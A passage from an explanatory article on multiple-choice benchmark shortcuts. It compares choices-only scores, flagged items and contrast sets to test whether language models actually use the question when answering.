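| All 12 datasets | 84.5 | 69.0 | 77 | 77 |

By the first count, models score 15.5 points higher on items that can be solved from the options, so removing those items would lower benchmark scores considerably. By the second count, the flagged items are no easier than the rest. Removing them left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, though a ranking can stay the same if all the models use a shortcut equally.

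The second comparison may hide an effect, because the unflagged items include those whose questions the models could guess. These are probably familiar textbook questions, which are easy anyway. Accuracy was higher on the flagged items than on those that the models couldn't solve from the options, by 11 points on HellaSwag, 10 on TruthfulQA (which had only about 25 flagged items) and 8 on SuperGPQA. There was almost no difference on ARC and MMLU. The gaps could mean that shortcuts helped the models even when they had the question, or that the flagged items were easier for some other reason.

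### Using the question when it is there

Like a hypothesis-only baseline in NLI, a choices-only score can't show whether a model uses the question when it has one. But the gap between the model's scores with and without the question gives a minimum for how often the question makes a difference. If a model gets 90% right with the question and 55% without it, the question must have made a difference on at least 35% of the items. On the 55% it got right without the question, the model may still use the question when it has one, or it may ignore it.

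A small gap between scores with and without the question is more concerning. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA without writing out their reasoning, they scored nearly as well without the questions as with them. Reasoning widened the gap for all three.

Balepur and colleagues also read traces for the same items with the question present. The models still recalled facts and eliminated options, but they no longer guessed at the question. Shallow cues appeared mostly after the model had solved the problem, as a check on its answer. This suggests that the models were using the question, but that inference again assumes that a trace reflects the computation behind it, which is uncertain.

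A contrast set can test whether a model uses the question without relying on its reasoning traces. For example, the item about exothermic reactions can keep its four options but have its question changed to "Which of these keeps food cold?" The gold answer is now the refrigerator. A model that picks the item not found in a kitchen will still choose the car engine, and so will a model that infers from the options that the question is about exothermic reactions. The first strategy is shallow and the second is skilful, but both fail because neither uses the question asked. A model that can use both strategies when the question is missing will still pass if it reads the question when given one.

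The dispute over strategies therefore matters less for a contrast set than for a choices-only score. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues recommended building benchmarks from pairs like Winograd schemas, and the 820 mined questions apply the same idea to existing datasets. The repaired kitchen item doesn't provide this kind of test, because the researchers report only the answer Gemini gave without seeing the question. We don't know whether Gemini would choose the car engine for the same reason if it could read the question.
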